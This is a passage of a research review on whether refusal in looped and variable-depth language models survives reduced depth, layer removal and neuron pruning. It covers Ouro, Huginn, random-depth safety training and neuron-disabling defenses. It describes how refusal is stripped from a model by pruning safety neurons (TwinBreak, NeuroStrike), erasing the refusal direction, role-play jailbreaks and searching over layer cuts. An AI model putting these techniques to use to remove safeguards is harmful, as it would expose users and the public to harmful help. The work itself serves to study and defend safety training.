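Zhu and colleagues measured safety by loop count a year before Azizi and colleagues, who say no earlier work had done so. Zhu's team gave Ouro models 330 harmful requests from a test set called HEx-PHI, had GPT-4o grade the answers, and found that harmfulness fell as the number of loops rose. Azizi's team found the same trend with different prompts and a different judge. In Zhu's tests, harmfulness kept falling from five to eight loops, which is more than Ouro was trained for, while the models' other abilities declined. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's OlympiadBench score, for example, dropped from 76.4% with four loops to 39.3% with eight. Some of the apparent gain in safety at those depths may just be a loss of competence.

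### Huginn holds out for longer

The released version of Huginn complied with 45.5% of harmful requests at full depth, so it refused too rarely for a useful test. Azizi and colleagues therefore gave it standard safety training, which rewarded refusals only after the final loop, and then reduced the number of loops.

| Loops | Answers to harmful prompts that passed | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
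|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | −0.194 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 42.7% | −0.050 | 43.2% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 0.453 | 19.4% |
| 8 | 97.3% | 0.523 | 4.0% |
| 16 | 98.5% | 0.568 | 3.1% |
| 32 | 98.1% | 0.570 | 3.1% |

Running only a quarter of the loops left refusal almost unchanged. Refusal was clearly weaker at four loops, where the rate of compliance with harmful requests was about six times the rate at full depth.

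This confirms that refusal can weaken at reduced depth in a second model family, but not that ability outlasts refusal. Azizi and colleagues report no task scores for Huginn at reduced depth. In earlier tests by Geiping and colleagues, the released model with four loops scored 23.3% on MMLU and 23.0% on the harder of two science tests, no better than guessing. It still scored 57.2% on the easier science test, compared with 69.9% at full depth. But the safety-trained version kept 79% of its refusal gap with four loops, so refusal was not the first thing lost.

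### The model detects harm before it can refuse

Azizi and colleagues trained probes on Ouro's internal state after each loop to find out what the missing loops contribute. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the AUC was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. Information about whether a request is harmful is therefore present after the first loop, as it is in the early layers of ordinary transformers.

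The refusal direction takes longer to settle. Azizi and colleagues computed it after each loop and measured its cosine similarity to the full-depth direction.

| Model | After 1 loop | After 2 loops | After 3 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.412 | 0.801 | 0.982 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.486 | 0.910 | 0.989 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.842 | 0.965 | 0.996 |

Suppose a harmful prompt adds a signal of strength 10 along the current refusal direction, but the output step responds only to the full-depth direction. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the output step would register a strength of 4.9 after one loop and 9.1 after two. If refusal required a strength of at least 6, the model would comply after one loop, even though a probe could still read the signal clearly.

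This account fits the larger model, whose direction settles earliest and which loses the least refusal, but not the two smaller ones. After one loop, Ouro-1.4B's direction is further from its final position than Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's, yet Ouro-1.4B keeps more than twice as much of its refusal gap.

Zhu and colleagues had instead suggested that shallow models give harmful answers because they can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. When they plotted Ouro-1.4B's internal states along the main directions of variation, the two kinds of prompt moved apart as loops were added. The probes weaken that explanation but don't contradict the plot, because a probe can pick up differences too small to show in it.

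### Removing the direction and putting it back

Azizi and colleagues then tested whether the refusal direction affects behavior. Removing it at full depth cut Ouro-1.4B's refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13% and raised harmful compliance from 5% to 85%. Refusals fell much less in the other two models, from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The researchers conclude that full-depth refusal depends on this one direction, but their results strongly support this only for Ouro-1.4B. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking still refused most harmful prompts without the direction, even though it loses the most refusal when it runs fewer loops.

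Adding the full-depth direction at one loop gave these results:

| Model | Refusal gap before | Refusal gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | −0.17 | 0.22 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.35 | 0.37 |

In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 32% to 91%, and refusals of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. Adding a random direction of the same length instead gave a gap of −0.05 between the harmful and harmless refusal rates, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. But the model wasn't repaired, because it now refused most harmless requests. The other two models refused more harmful and harmless prompts alike, and their gaps barely changed.

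That mixed result is weaker evidence against the account than it seems. Pushing every prompt toward refusal by the same amount gives the model no information about which requests are harmful, so it widens the gap in refusal rates only if harmful prompts are already closer to being refused. If refusal needs a score of 5, and harmful prompts score 3 while harmless ones score 1, adding 3 makes the model refuse only the harmful ones. If the harmless prompts score 2.5 instead, it refuses both.

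It is also unclear why the direction settles late. Azizi and colleagues attribute this to safety training that acts at only one depth, which is how their version of Huginn was trained. That explanation is harder to apply to Ouro, because Zhu and colleagues describe no separate safety stage. They also scored predictions at every loop throughout pretraining, including a late stage with instruction data. If Ouro learned to refuse from that data, its shallow states received some of that training too.

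### Two repairs that need no retraining

An operator might hope that the model itself would spend more loops on harmful requests. Ouro has an exit gate, a small component that estimates after each loop whether to stop. The model stops once the accumulated probability of exiting passes a threshold set by the operator. Zhu and colleagues trained the gate with a target for continuing:

$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

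where $I$ is how much the latest loop reduced the error in predicting the next token, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, and no improvement gives 0.44. Nothing in this formula rewards the gate for waiting until a refusal has formed. Even for ordinary accuracy, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, found that Ouro's gates were competitive with simpler stopping rules but not always the best.

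A prompt's harmfulness barely affected when the gates stopped the model. At the threshold that made it stop earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran an average of 2.44 loops on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones. Across all models and thresholds, the difference never exceeded 0.058 loops.

The gate did help Ouro-1.4B, however. At the gate's earliest-stopping threshold, the model used 46% of its full computation and had a refusal gap of 0.703, almost equal to its full-depth gap of 0.712 before filtering. A fixed loop count with the same average computation would have given about 0.466. The gate may have used more loops on the particular prompts or tokens that needed them, which an average would hide. It didn't help the other two models in this way. Common serving software may not support the gate. Wang and colleagues had to run every loop for every token because their serving software couldn't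 use it.

Another stopping rule might respond more to content. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop looping once its predictions barely changed, and it ran about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Nobody has tested whether that rule protects refusal.

The other repair is to choose the depth for each request. Azizi and colleagues simulated a router that used correct harmful and harmless labels to assign the two groups different loop counts, within a fixed average. On Ouro-1.4B, this did little better than using one depth for everything, and sometimes did worse. An idealized router that picked the best depth for each prompt from the results at every depth reached a gap of 0.896 with an average of 1.52 loops. They conclude that the right depth depends on the individual prompt, not just on whether it is harmful. The 0.896 figure is inflated, because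 the model gets up to four chances to respond correctly to each prompt.

The simulated router also failed partly because harmful prompts made up 57% of the test. Giving them all four loops and the harmless ones two would take an average of 3.13 loops, too many to save much computation. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use. If they were one in a thousand, the same policy would average 2.002 loops. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the rates in the first table imply a refusal gap of 0.811 under that policy, close to the full-depth 0.827. But the router would have to recognize harmful requests reliably, including disguised ones, and an operator with such a detector could just block them. Azizi and colleagues instead used safety training at randomly chosen depths, which worked better.

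### Few models, all of them small

All the detailed evidence on refusal comes from one research group, which tested two model families with 1.4 to 3.5 billion parameters and used judges from a single developer. The choice of models was limited, since Wang and colleagues knew of no open family except Ouro that combined an adjustable loop count with strong reasoning.

The larger Ouro models kept more of their refusal gap when run for one loop, but two sizes can't establish a trend. When Azizi and colleagues trimmed answers to equal length, the one-loop gap was 13% of its full-depth value in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 72% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. For the base models, it was 35% at the smaller size and 44% at the larger, though the 44% is relative to three loops instead of four. Some people have speculated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also reuses its layers. If it does, these experiments give little indication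 of how fewer loops would affect its refusals.

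## Whether training for variable depth makes safety harder to remove

Developers can train a model to work at several depths from the start, usually to make it cheaper to run. This could make refusal easier to remove, because the model might stay capable after losing the layers it needs to refuse, or harder, because refusal might be spread across so many layers that removing a few wouldn't end it. The effect depends largely on whether the developer also varies the depth during refusal training or only during the rest of training.

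### Four ways to train for missing or moved layers

The oldest method comes from image classifiers. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, let a random draw decide which layers run in each training step. Leaving out a detail of their architecture, the rule is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell\, f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where the gate $b_\ell$ is 1 with probability $p_\ell$ and 0 otherwise. When the gate is 0, the vector passes on unchanged, as it does in a skip. Later layers depend on what the early ones extract, so the early ones run more often:

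$$p_\ell = 1 - \frac{\ell}{L}(1 - p_L)$$

Huang and colleagues set $p_L$, the probability that the last layer runs in a training step, to 0.5. In a 32-layer network, layer 16 would run in 75% of training steps, and just under 24 layers would run in an average step. After training, every layer runs, and its output is multiplied by its own probability $p_\ell$ to match its average contribution during training.

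Stochastic depth was designed to train very deep networks faster and more accurately. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, it cut the error rate from 6.41% to 5.25%. Tolerance of missing layers was a side effect. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that image networks trained this way tolerate skipped layers after deployment.

Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, applied the idea to transformers with the goal of making them tolerate missing layers. Their method, LayerDrop, gives every layer the same chance of being dropped during training, 20% in most of their experiments. At that rate, a 16-layer model runs all its layers together in fewer than 3% of training steps. After training one such language model, Fan and colleagues removed every other layer. The eight-layer version had a perplexity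 of 20.78, and further training improved this only slightly, to 20.56. Transformers trained without LayerDrop did poorly after the same kind of pruning. Even with LayerDrop, removing the whole first half or the whole last half was particularly harmful.

LayerSkip prepares a language model to stop early. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, drop later layers more often than earlier ones. The first layer always runs, and a layer halfway up is dropped about 41% as often as the last one. They also add an early-exit loss. Training normally scores only the prediction that the model makes from its final vector, but LayerSkip also scores predictions from intermediate layers:

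$$J = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\, \mathrm{CE}\big(g(h_\ell),\, y\big)$$

Here $g$ is the model's single output step, $y$ is the correct next token, CE is the usual prediction error, and the weights $w_\ell$ add up to 1 and grow with depth. Scoring every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so Elhoushi and colleagues score only some layers at a time. They report speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times when early layers draft tokens and the remaining layers check them. Refusal is at risk only if an operator exits early without this check.

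The fourth method changes the order of the layers instead of their number. In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image transformers with the layers in a new random order for each batch of pictures. The ordinary version of one 12-layer model classified 82.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly in the normal order and 0.1% in a random order. After LayerShuffle, it scored 75.2% in the normal order and 62.8% in a random one. Sun and colleagues saw a much smaller drop when they shuffled the layers of ordinary language models, probably because they left the outer layers in place.

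Freiberger and colleagues used LayerDrop to train a model to tolerate missing layers, but the model still failed when its layers ran in random order. They also found that layers trained with LayerShuffle tend to produce smaller outputs when they are far from their original position. If refusal layers in a language model behaved this way, moving them could weaken refusal almost as much as deleting them, while the model kept working.

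### Why it could make refusal easier to remove

Suppose a developer trains a language model with LayerDrop, which teaches it to predict text when layers are missing. If the developer then keeps all layers running while training the model to refuse, that training never rewards it for refusing when layers are missing.

In case (a) of the ten-layer toy model, two layers produce refusal, and losing either one ends it. The model needs five of its ten task points, so it can lose up to five layers and still do its ordinary work. If LayerDrop lowers the requirement to three points, the model can lose up to seven. A random cut of five layers removes at least one refusal layer 78% of the time, and a random cut of seven does so 93% of the time. A cut of a given size is no more likely to end refusal than before, but the model can now keep working after larger cuts, which are more likely to end it.

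Removing layers from an ordinary transformer damages its other abilities as well as its safety behavior, which gives the safety behavior some accidental protection. When Li and Harris tested models that had lost a quarter of their layers, the models answered more harmful requests but could hardly do arithmetic or finish an answer. Depth-robust training would remove that protection. It would also give operators a reason to cut layers, since the training is meant to let them do so.

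One weakness in this argument is that refusal training at full depth might also undo some of the tolerance the model learned earlier, so that both ability and refusal need all the layers again. Fan and colleagues kept using LayerDrop while fine-tuning models for particular tasks, so their results don't show how well the tolerance survives fine-tuning without it.

Huginn comes close to this scenario, because its pretraining used random loop counts but its standard safety training scored only the final loop. At four loops, its refusals were weaker and its exam scores were lower, so it supports the argument's claim about refusal better than the claim about ability.

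### Why it could make refusal harder to remove

The opposite prediction applies when the developer also drops layers during refusal training. Suppose that refusal depends on one particular layer, and that LayerDrop removes each layer 20% of the time. The model will then fail to refuse in about a fifth of the training steps on harmful prompts, and each failure pushes the weights toward producing refusal some other way. If any one of $k$ layers can produce refusal, all of them are missing with probability

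$$0.2^k$$

which is 20% for one layer, 4% for two and 0.8% for three. Training therefore rewards the model for developing backups. The reward shrinks with each backup, because fewer failures remain to correct.

Training for variable depth can make a model safe under typical layer removals but still leave it unsafe under others, because it samples only some of the possible combinations. A 32-layer model, for example, has 906,192 ways to lose exactly six layers.

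LayerSkip and stochastic depth rarely drop early layers, so they do little to train other layers to compensate for losing them. Zhao, Li and colleagues found most of their candidate safety layers early in the network, where these methods would help least. An early-exit loss on refusals would encourage the model to produce refusals from intermediate layers. That should help when later layers are missing, but it could make refusal depend more on the early layers.

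The two predictions are compatible because they describe different training. Refusal should become easier to remove if only the model's abilities are trained at many depths, but harder to remove if refusal is trained that way too, at least by the kinds of layer cuts used in training.

### Random-depth safety training in Ouro

Azizi and colleagues compared ways of teaching refusal to Ouro-1.4B, which normally runs four loops. Each version used LoRA with the same data and schedule. Standard training scored only the answer after the last loop. Random-depth training scored the answer after one of the four loops, picked at random for each example. The rates for harmful and harmless prompts again exclude broken answers.

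| Version | Loops | Harmful compliance | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1 | 27.0% | 40.0% | 0.264 | 43.3% |
| | 2 | 23.6% | 15.1% | 0.565 | 70.0% |
| | 4 | 7.9% | 15.0% | 0.737 | 78.3% |
| Standard safety training | 1 | 0.9% | 86.5% | 0.118 | 31.7% |
| | 2 | 1.2% | 44.9% | 0.539 | 61.7% |
| | 4 | 0.4% | 23.6% | 0.741 | 80.0% |
| Random-depth safety training | 1 | 0.8% | 58.5% | 0.399 | 30.0% |
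| | 2 | 1.2% | 27.5% | 0.701 | 66.7% |
| | 4 | 1.5% | 17.6% | 0.797 | 78.3% |

After standard training, the model almost never gave harmful help, even at one loop. But it did so by refusing nearly everything, and its refusal gap was smaller than the released model's. Random-depth training gave the same low compliance with much less over-refusal. A third version, which scored a mixture of all the loops weighted by the model's exit gate, did worst at one loop and refused 92.6% of harmless prompts, so including every depth in the score was not enough by itself.

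A model that refuses 58.5% of harmless prompts and solves 30% of grade-school math problems is still not very useful. With two loops, a more realistic setting, random-depth training lowered over-refusal from 44.9% to 27.5%.

Azizi and colleagues repeated both kinds of training three times. At one loop, the refusal gap ranged from 0.371 to 0.520 after random-depth training and from 0.024 to 0.118 after standard training. Over-refusal ranged from 44.8% to 61.3% after random-depth training and from 86.5% to 92.1% after standard training. At two loops, the refusal gaps overlapped, ranging from 0.644 to 0.733 after random-depth training and from 0.539 to 0.669 after standard training. The advantage of random-depth training is therefore clearest at one loop, a depth that few operators would choose.

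The paper's notes on its scope don't match these results. They describe only one training run per method and give over-refusal of 49.5% at one loop after random-depth training, not 58.5%. The detailed results of the repeated runs are probably more recent. Both figures are far below the over-refusal from standard training.

Full-depth GSM8K accuracy was 78.3% both before and after random-depth training, but the training data included 600 GSM8K practice problems, which might have raised the later score and masked a small drop. Over the three runs, accuracy averaged 75.0% after random-depth training and 78.9% after standard training, a difference of about five problems out of 120. Random-depth training may therefore reduce accuracy slightly or not at all.

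After standard training, the one-loop model kept a smaller share of its refusal gap than of its GSM8K accuracy in every repeated run. After random-depth training, it kept a larger share of its refusal gap in every run, although the difference could be due to chance in two of the three. In this model, random-depth training largely removed the tendency for refusal to fail before ability, which is what makes shallow settings dangerous.

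Standard training protected against a role-play jailbreak better than random-depth training did. The highest rate of harmful compliance at any depth was 72.1% for the released model, 23.3% after random-depth training and 15.5% after standard training. Part of the standard version's advantage came from refusing more prompts of all kinds. At full depth, it refused 53.8% of harmless prompts in the same role-play format, compared with 37.6% for the random-depth version.

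Azizi and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal further by adding 700 harmful-looking but harmless prompts to the random-depth training. Over-refusal at one loop was then 46.5%, compared with 42.5% when they added 700 ordinary instructions instead, so the harmful-looking prompts had no special benefit.

### Huginn shows the opposite trade-off

In Huginn, random-depth training kept harmful compliance at or below 4.0% at every depth tested, from 1 to 32 loops. After standard training, harmful compliance was 19.4% at four loops. Nearly all the answers after random-depth training were readable. At one loop, 96.2% of the answers to harmful prompts were readable, compared with 11.9% after standard training.

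The refusal gap is less encouraging because it was smaller after random-depth training than after standard training (0.379 versus 0.453 at four loops, and 0.532 versus 0.570 at 32 loops). At one loop it was only 0.003, so the model refused harmful and harmless prompts almost equally often. Its low compliance at that depth therefore doesn't show that it recognized harmful requests and refused them.

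The same change in training helped the two models in different ways. In Ouro, it left compliance about the same and made the model better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. In Huginn, it lowered compliance at shallow settings but made the model slightly worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests at four loops and above. Both results support training refusal at the depths an operator will use, but harmful compliance alone makes Huginn's shallow settings look better than they are.

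### Loops are easier to train for than missing layers

Ouro runs the same weights in all four of its loops, so when training adjusts them to produce a refusal after one loop, the change also applies in the other three, and the model doesn't need a backup in another layer. When an ordinary transformer loses a layer, it loses that layer's weights entirely, so it can still refuse only if its other layers can produce the refusal.

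In Ouro, random-depth training also has to cover only four normal depths, each of which gets a quarter of the examples, whereas a 32-layer transformer has about 4.3 billion possible subsets of layers. The Ouro experiment therefore shows that refusal can be trained to work at a few known depths, but not that refusal depends on no single layer.

To test that claim directly, researchers could give two copies of an ordinary chat model the same refusal training, one with all its layers running and the other with LayerDrop. They would then delete the same layers from both and measure refusal, over-refusal and ordinary ability. The original LayerDrop results can't replace this test because Fan and colleagues measured translation, summarization, question answering and language understanding in models that had never learned to refuse.

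SafeDepth offers only indirect evidence, because its safety training changed which layers run and left the weights in those layers as they were.

### Removing safety neurons so that others take over

Several recent methods apply the backup idea to neurons, the individual units inside a layer's MLP. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) start from the finding that a few percent of a model's neurons can be critical for refusal. They disable those neurons during fine-tuning so the rest of the model has to learn to refuse without them.

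They first use an existing technique to find the safety neurons and rank them by importance. They then freeze these neurons and switch them off in stages, starting with the most important. Meanwhile, they train the model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the safe answer relative to the harmful one. By the end, all the original safety neurons are off. The researchers then switch them back on, so the finished model has both the original neurons and whatever learned to replace them. The process uses only 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 ordinary ones.

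They tested the training against two methods that remove safety neurons, TwinBreak and NeuroStrike, and against erasing the refusal direction. Scores in the first three result columns run from 0, for answers that give no harmful help, to 1. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, averaged over ten kinds of reworded prompt. Each cell shows the values before and after the training.

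| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction erased | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

The TwinBreak scores are based on the most harmful of five answers to each prompt, one from each round of pruning, so they overstate how harmful any single pruned model is. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran TwinBreak again on the trained models, so it could search for new safety neurons instead of removing only the old ones. When they tripled the number of rounds, removing about 15% of the neurons, the scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

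A control experiment on Gemma supports their explanation. Without any training, the TwinBreak score was 0.71. The same fine-tuning lowered it to 0.52 with no neurons switched off and to 0.50 with random neurons switched off. Switching off the safety neurons lowered it to 0.38 when done all at once and to 0.23 when done gradually. Ordinary safety training therefore accounts for some of the improvement, but most of it depends on switching off the safety neurons.

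The measured side effects were small. Over-refusal rose from 2% to 4% in Gemma and stayed the same or fell in the other models, though this test was fairly easy because its 100 prompts came from the same collection as 150 of the training prompts. Most scores on general tests changed by less than four points in either direction. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where scores rose by 9 to 14 points. TruthfulQA scores had fallen in earlier work when researchers erased the refusal direction, so they seem closely tied to safety training.

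Other defenses show why one test of robustness isn't enough. Circuit Breaker, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful internal states, lowered Llama-3-8B's TwinBreak score from 0.81 to 0.16 but its NeuroStrike score only from 0.84 to 0.79. Deep Refusal resisted both kinds of pruning and the loss of the refusal direction, but it refused 48% of the harmless prompts.

None of these experiments deleted a layer. Addition by Subtraction requires the model to refuse without certain neurons, but the neurons that replace them could be in the same layers, and deleting such a layer would remove both. The model also resists losing the refusal direction better, which suggests that refusal has become less concentrated, but several refusal signals can all depend on one layer.

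Similar methods differ in which neurons they disable and when. *Mask2Shield* (2026) switches off safety neurons only while the model trains on harmful prompts, and separately trains it to keep giving complete answers to harmless ones. Its way of scoring neurons comes from SafeNeuron (2026). *NeuronGuard* (2026) updates its list of neurons throughout training, on the grounds that the list becomes outdated as the weights change. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, however, found that one fixed list was enough to defeat the attacks they tried.

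### Editing whole layers as a defense

Zhao, Li and colleagues searched for safety-critical layers mainly in order to strengthen them. Their defense, Layer-specific Editing, changes the weights of the layers that the search found, along with a few middle layers that contributed little to refusal before. It trains them on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The loss is

$$-\log P(\text{safe answer} \mid \text{harmful prompt},\, h_t)$$

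for several late layers $t$, where $h_t$ is the vector leaving that layer. This resembles LayerSkip's early-exit loss, applied only to refusal. Because all the scored layers are close to the end, however, it trains the model to refuse without its last few layers at most.

The method cut the success rates of five kinds of jailbreak on Mistral-7B from 85–100% to 8.1–13.4%. The model's compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 64.8% to zero. In Llama2-7B, which was safer to begin with, no jailbreak succeeded more than 0.9% of the time after editing. LoRA training on the same data was much less effective, and Mistral-7B still complied with 32.1% of plain harmful requests.

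Editing a single early layer in Mistral-7B cut jailbreak success to between 12.3% and 39.9%, while editing a single late layer left it at 78.4% or more. Editing several early layers together gave strong protection but lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 7.26 to 6.64. Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the model becoming more sensitive to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Editing middle layers in place of some of the early ones raised the score to 7.08 with similar protection.

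These results show that more layers can take part in refusal, but not that refusal would survive the loss of a layer. The main tests use jailbreak prompts, which leave the network intact. Strengthening a few important layers could make the model depend on them more. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the original search for harmful deletions on the edited model.

### Cost-cutting and deliberate removal are different problems

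An operator who cuts depth to save money chooses from a few settings, usually without considering refusal. A developer can train refusal at those settings and test each one before release. Azizi and colleagues designed their training for this situation and explicitly exclude attackers who can change the weights. Their training set was small, so adding this training would take a developer little effort.

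Depth-robust safety training can protect well against accidental loss of refusal but still do little to stop someone who searches for a way to remove it. Suppose that after this training, only 1% of possible cuts end refusal while keeping the model useful. An operator who picks one cut at random has a 1% chance of hitting such a cut. Someone who tries 100 random cuts and tests each one has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

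In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko consider attackers who can inspect the weights, remove neurons and alter internal states, but not attackers who fine-tune the model on harmful answers. Backups don't obviously help against fine-tuning, which can change the original safety neurons and their replacements together. Retraining can also leave refusal weak unintentionally, as with the pruned Qwen model in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*.

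Another approach is to make refusal inseparable from ability, as in case (c) of the toy model, where deleting one of the refusal layers also ruins the task. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, after its training, removing safety neurons reduced the model's accuracy on harmless tasks substantially more than before. An attacker could still remove those neurons, but the model would be less useful.

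Training for variable depth tends to make safety easier to remove, because it is meant to keep the model capable when parts of the network are missing. Releasing the weights of such a model lets people run it with less compute, but also gives anyone looking for an unsafe version more working models to choose from.
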